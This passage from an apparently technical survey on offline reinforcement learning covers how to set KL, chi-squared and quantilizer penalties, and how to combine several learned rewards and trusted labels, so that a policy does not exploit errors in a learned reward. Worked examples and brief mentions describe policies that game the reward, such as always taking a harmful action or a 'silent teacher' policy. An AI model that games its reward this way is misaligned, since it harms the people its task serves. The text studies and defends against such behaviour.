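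Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the reward itself to adjust a KL penalty while training image generators, aiming to let the model learn quickly at first and to limit exploitation of the reward later. They report competitive rewards with less exploitation, which they checked with preference models not used in training. A designer who has only demonstrations doesn't have separate preference models for this check.

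### Choosing a distance instead of a weight

A designer can also set a target for the divergence and let the algorithm find the weight, for example by raising $\beta$ slightly whenever the policy is too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy is too close. The resulting policy then doesn't depend on the reward's units. Multiplying the learned reward in the four-action example by ten turns $\beta = 2$ from a good choice into a very bad one, but a target of 0.05 nats still gives the same policy.

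The designer still has to choose the target. One way is to decide how much harm is tolerable. Suppose people who know the task review 1,000 independent choices and find no harmful ones. If the demonstrator's harm rate were above 0.3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of such a clean sample. Suppose the designer will accept a harm rate of at most 3% from the new policy. Raising the rate of any event from $p$ to $h$ requires a KL divergence of at least

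$$h\log\frac{h}{p} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.003$ and $h = 0.03$, this is 0.042 nats. A policy within that distance of the demonstrator stays under the 3% limit, no matter which actions the learned reward overrates. In the four-action example, this distance corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 2.15. The resulting policy takes D 0.6% of the time and earns 1.30, almost as much as with the best $\beta$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gives the same 3% limit.

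The budget is very small when the choices are whole episodes. A review of 1,000 harmless episodes allows 0.042 nats per episode, and a review of 100,000 allows 0.18. The policy that learned to play a silent teacher had a budget of 20 nats per conversation. The calculation assumes that reviewers can recognize harm and that the designer measures distance from the demonstrator, not from a flawed clone.

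A target, unlike a fixed weight, can make the policy overreact to tiny differences in learned reward. If two common actions have learned rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, a fixed weight of 2 hardly changes their proportions, but an algorithm that must reach its target will keep lowering $\beta$ until the difference produces a large change in behavior. An upper limit combined with a minimum $\beta$ avoids this.

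### The rule based on correlation

The theorem about correlated rewards leads to a formula for the strength. Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the learned return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with

$$\lambda = \sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The designer can use the logged demonstrations to estimate $\sigma_{\hat r}$, the standard deviation of the learned reward, but not $c$, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward. Solving for the best policy in the four-action example shows what happens if the designer guesses $c$ wrongly.

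| Assumed correlation | $\lambda$ | Takes B | Takes D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 52% | 0.5% | 1.47 |
| 0.74 (correct) | 0.41 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 98% | 2% | 1.74 |
| 0.98 | 0.12 | 94% | 6% | 1.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0% | 100% | −10.00 |

With the correct correlation, the policy earns 1.82, compared with at most 1.31 under any KL penalty. The rule still works well with moderate errors in $c$, and guessing too low is much safer than guessing close to 1. But if the labeled log doesn't include D, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, which makes the penalty zero, and the policy always takes D.

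The formula narrows the search because $\lambda$ cannot exceed $\sigma_{\hat r}$. In their chi-squared experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried strengths from 1% to 100% of $\sigma_{\hat r}$, with a lower minimum for the chatbot. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties appeared to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on action probabilities, so a poor guess should do less harm with them.

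The theorem's lower bound on true improvement can also be used to score finished policies. Among the KL-penalized policies in the table at the start of this section, the bound is correctly highest for $\beta = 2$. But the bound also depends on $c$. If the designer assumes a correlation of 0.9, the bound is positive and highest for $\beta = 1$, even though that policy's true reward is lower than the demonstrator's.

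### Several learned rewards

Fitting several rewards to different parts of the log, or with different network designs, gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Suppose three fitted rewards agree on A, B and C but assign 5, 0 and −4 to D. The designer trains policies on the first reward and scores each policy by the lowest of its three average rewards. This score peaks at a $\beta$ of about 1.3, where the true reward is 1.28.

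The designer avoids exploitation without using the true reward, but only because the rewards assign D very different values. If those values were 4, 5 and 6, as they might well be when the rewards are fitted to the same log, the score would keep rising as $\beta$ fell, just as the learned reward does.

### Trusted labels and user control

A few reliable judgments are much more useful if they concern actions that the new policy takes more often than the demonstrator does. At $\beta = 1$, the policy takes D 36 times as often as the demonstrator and B 1.8 times as often. If the designer sorts actions by this ratio and asks an expert about the top one first, a single label reveals the error. Finding it by labeling random choices from the log would usually take hundreds of labels. However, the ratio depends on the clone's probabilities, so an error in the clone can push D down the list.

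In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026) ask for comparisons between a logged action and the action the policy proposes in the same state. They query only proposals that a separate network estimates to be near the data. The algorithm applies a weaker constraint where the policy's action resembles the data and a stronger one where it doesn't. On D4RL, the method was competitive with or better than earlier ones.

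The answers to the queries, however, came from the value estimates of a stronger policy, not from people. Zhou and colleagues had trained that policy partly with new trials. The filter also rejects the strangest proposals, which makes training more stable but may leave the worst errors in the reward unlabeled. The method is no longer strictly offline once it asks for any new judgments.

The designer can also leave the choice to the user by training one policy network that takes $\beta$ as an input, over many values of $\beta$. The user starts with a high value and lowers it while watching the results. This requires no retraining, and different users can accept different amounts of risk. But it relies on the user to judge the true reward, and the tests take place during real use. In the four-action example, a user who lowers $\beta$ from 2 to 1 sees D about once in 28 decisions instead of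 once in 157, which may be acceptable for a writing assistant but wouldn't be for a car.

The next table lists what each approach requires and what its tests used.

| Approach | What the designer must have | Reward labels and trials in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance score (Kim and colleagues) | Successful demonstrations | No reward labels; trials only to check rankings |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (Paine and colleagues) | Correct rewards in the log | True reward labels; trials only to check rankings |
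| SOReL and TOReL (Fellows and colleagues) | Correct rewards and good dynamics models | True reward labels; no trials for tuning |
| Testing several policies (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov; Jackson and colleagues) | A way to run policies and score them | True reward labels and trials |
| ASPC (Tan and colleagues) | Correct rewards in the log | True reward labels |
| Correlation rule (Laidlaw and colleagues) | An estimate of the correlation | Online training; best strength chosen by true reward |
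| Preference queries (Zhou and colleagues) | Someone to compare actions | True reward labels; simulated expert trained with trials |

### A procedure for a designer with only demonstrations

None of these methods finds the best strength from demonstrations alone, but a designer can use them to set limits and choose cautiously within those limits.

1. Set aside some whole episodes. Fit several clones and several rewards to different parts of the remaining log.
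2. Review as many episodes as possible for harm, decide how much harm is tolerable, and calculate the divergence budget. If nobody can review them, decide how many times the demonstrator's unknown harm rate would be acceptable and use a quantilizer with $q$ equal to one over that number.
3. Train policies at a wide range of strengths. Include a plain clone and a policy trained with zero reward, to see whether the learned reward affects behavior at all.
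4. Estimate each policy's divergence from every clone over a whole episode. Discard the policy if any of these estimates exceeds the budget.
5. Score the remaining policies with all the fitted rewards and look at each one's lowest gain over the clone. If several have similar gains, take the one with the strongest constraint.
6. Inspect the actions whose probabilities rose the most. If any looks harmful or hard to explain, strengthen the constraint or remove the action.
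7. If no policy shows a clear gain, use the clone.

In step 5, off-policy evaluation can estimate the return under each fitted reward. The designer should trust these estimates more for policies that stay close to the data.

This procedure can't rule out an error that all the fitted rewards share, or a rare action that all the clones make too likely. It also can't detect a demonstrator's frequent bad habit if the reviewers see nothing wrong with it. The estimates of divergence over whole episodes may be wrong too, because the designer can't run the policy to see which states it reaches. The tests with frozen and hacking policies showed that some tasks may have no suitable strength. Even a policy that passes every step may earn less true reward than the clone, because the budget limits how often harm occurs but doesn't guarantee improvement.
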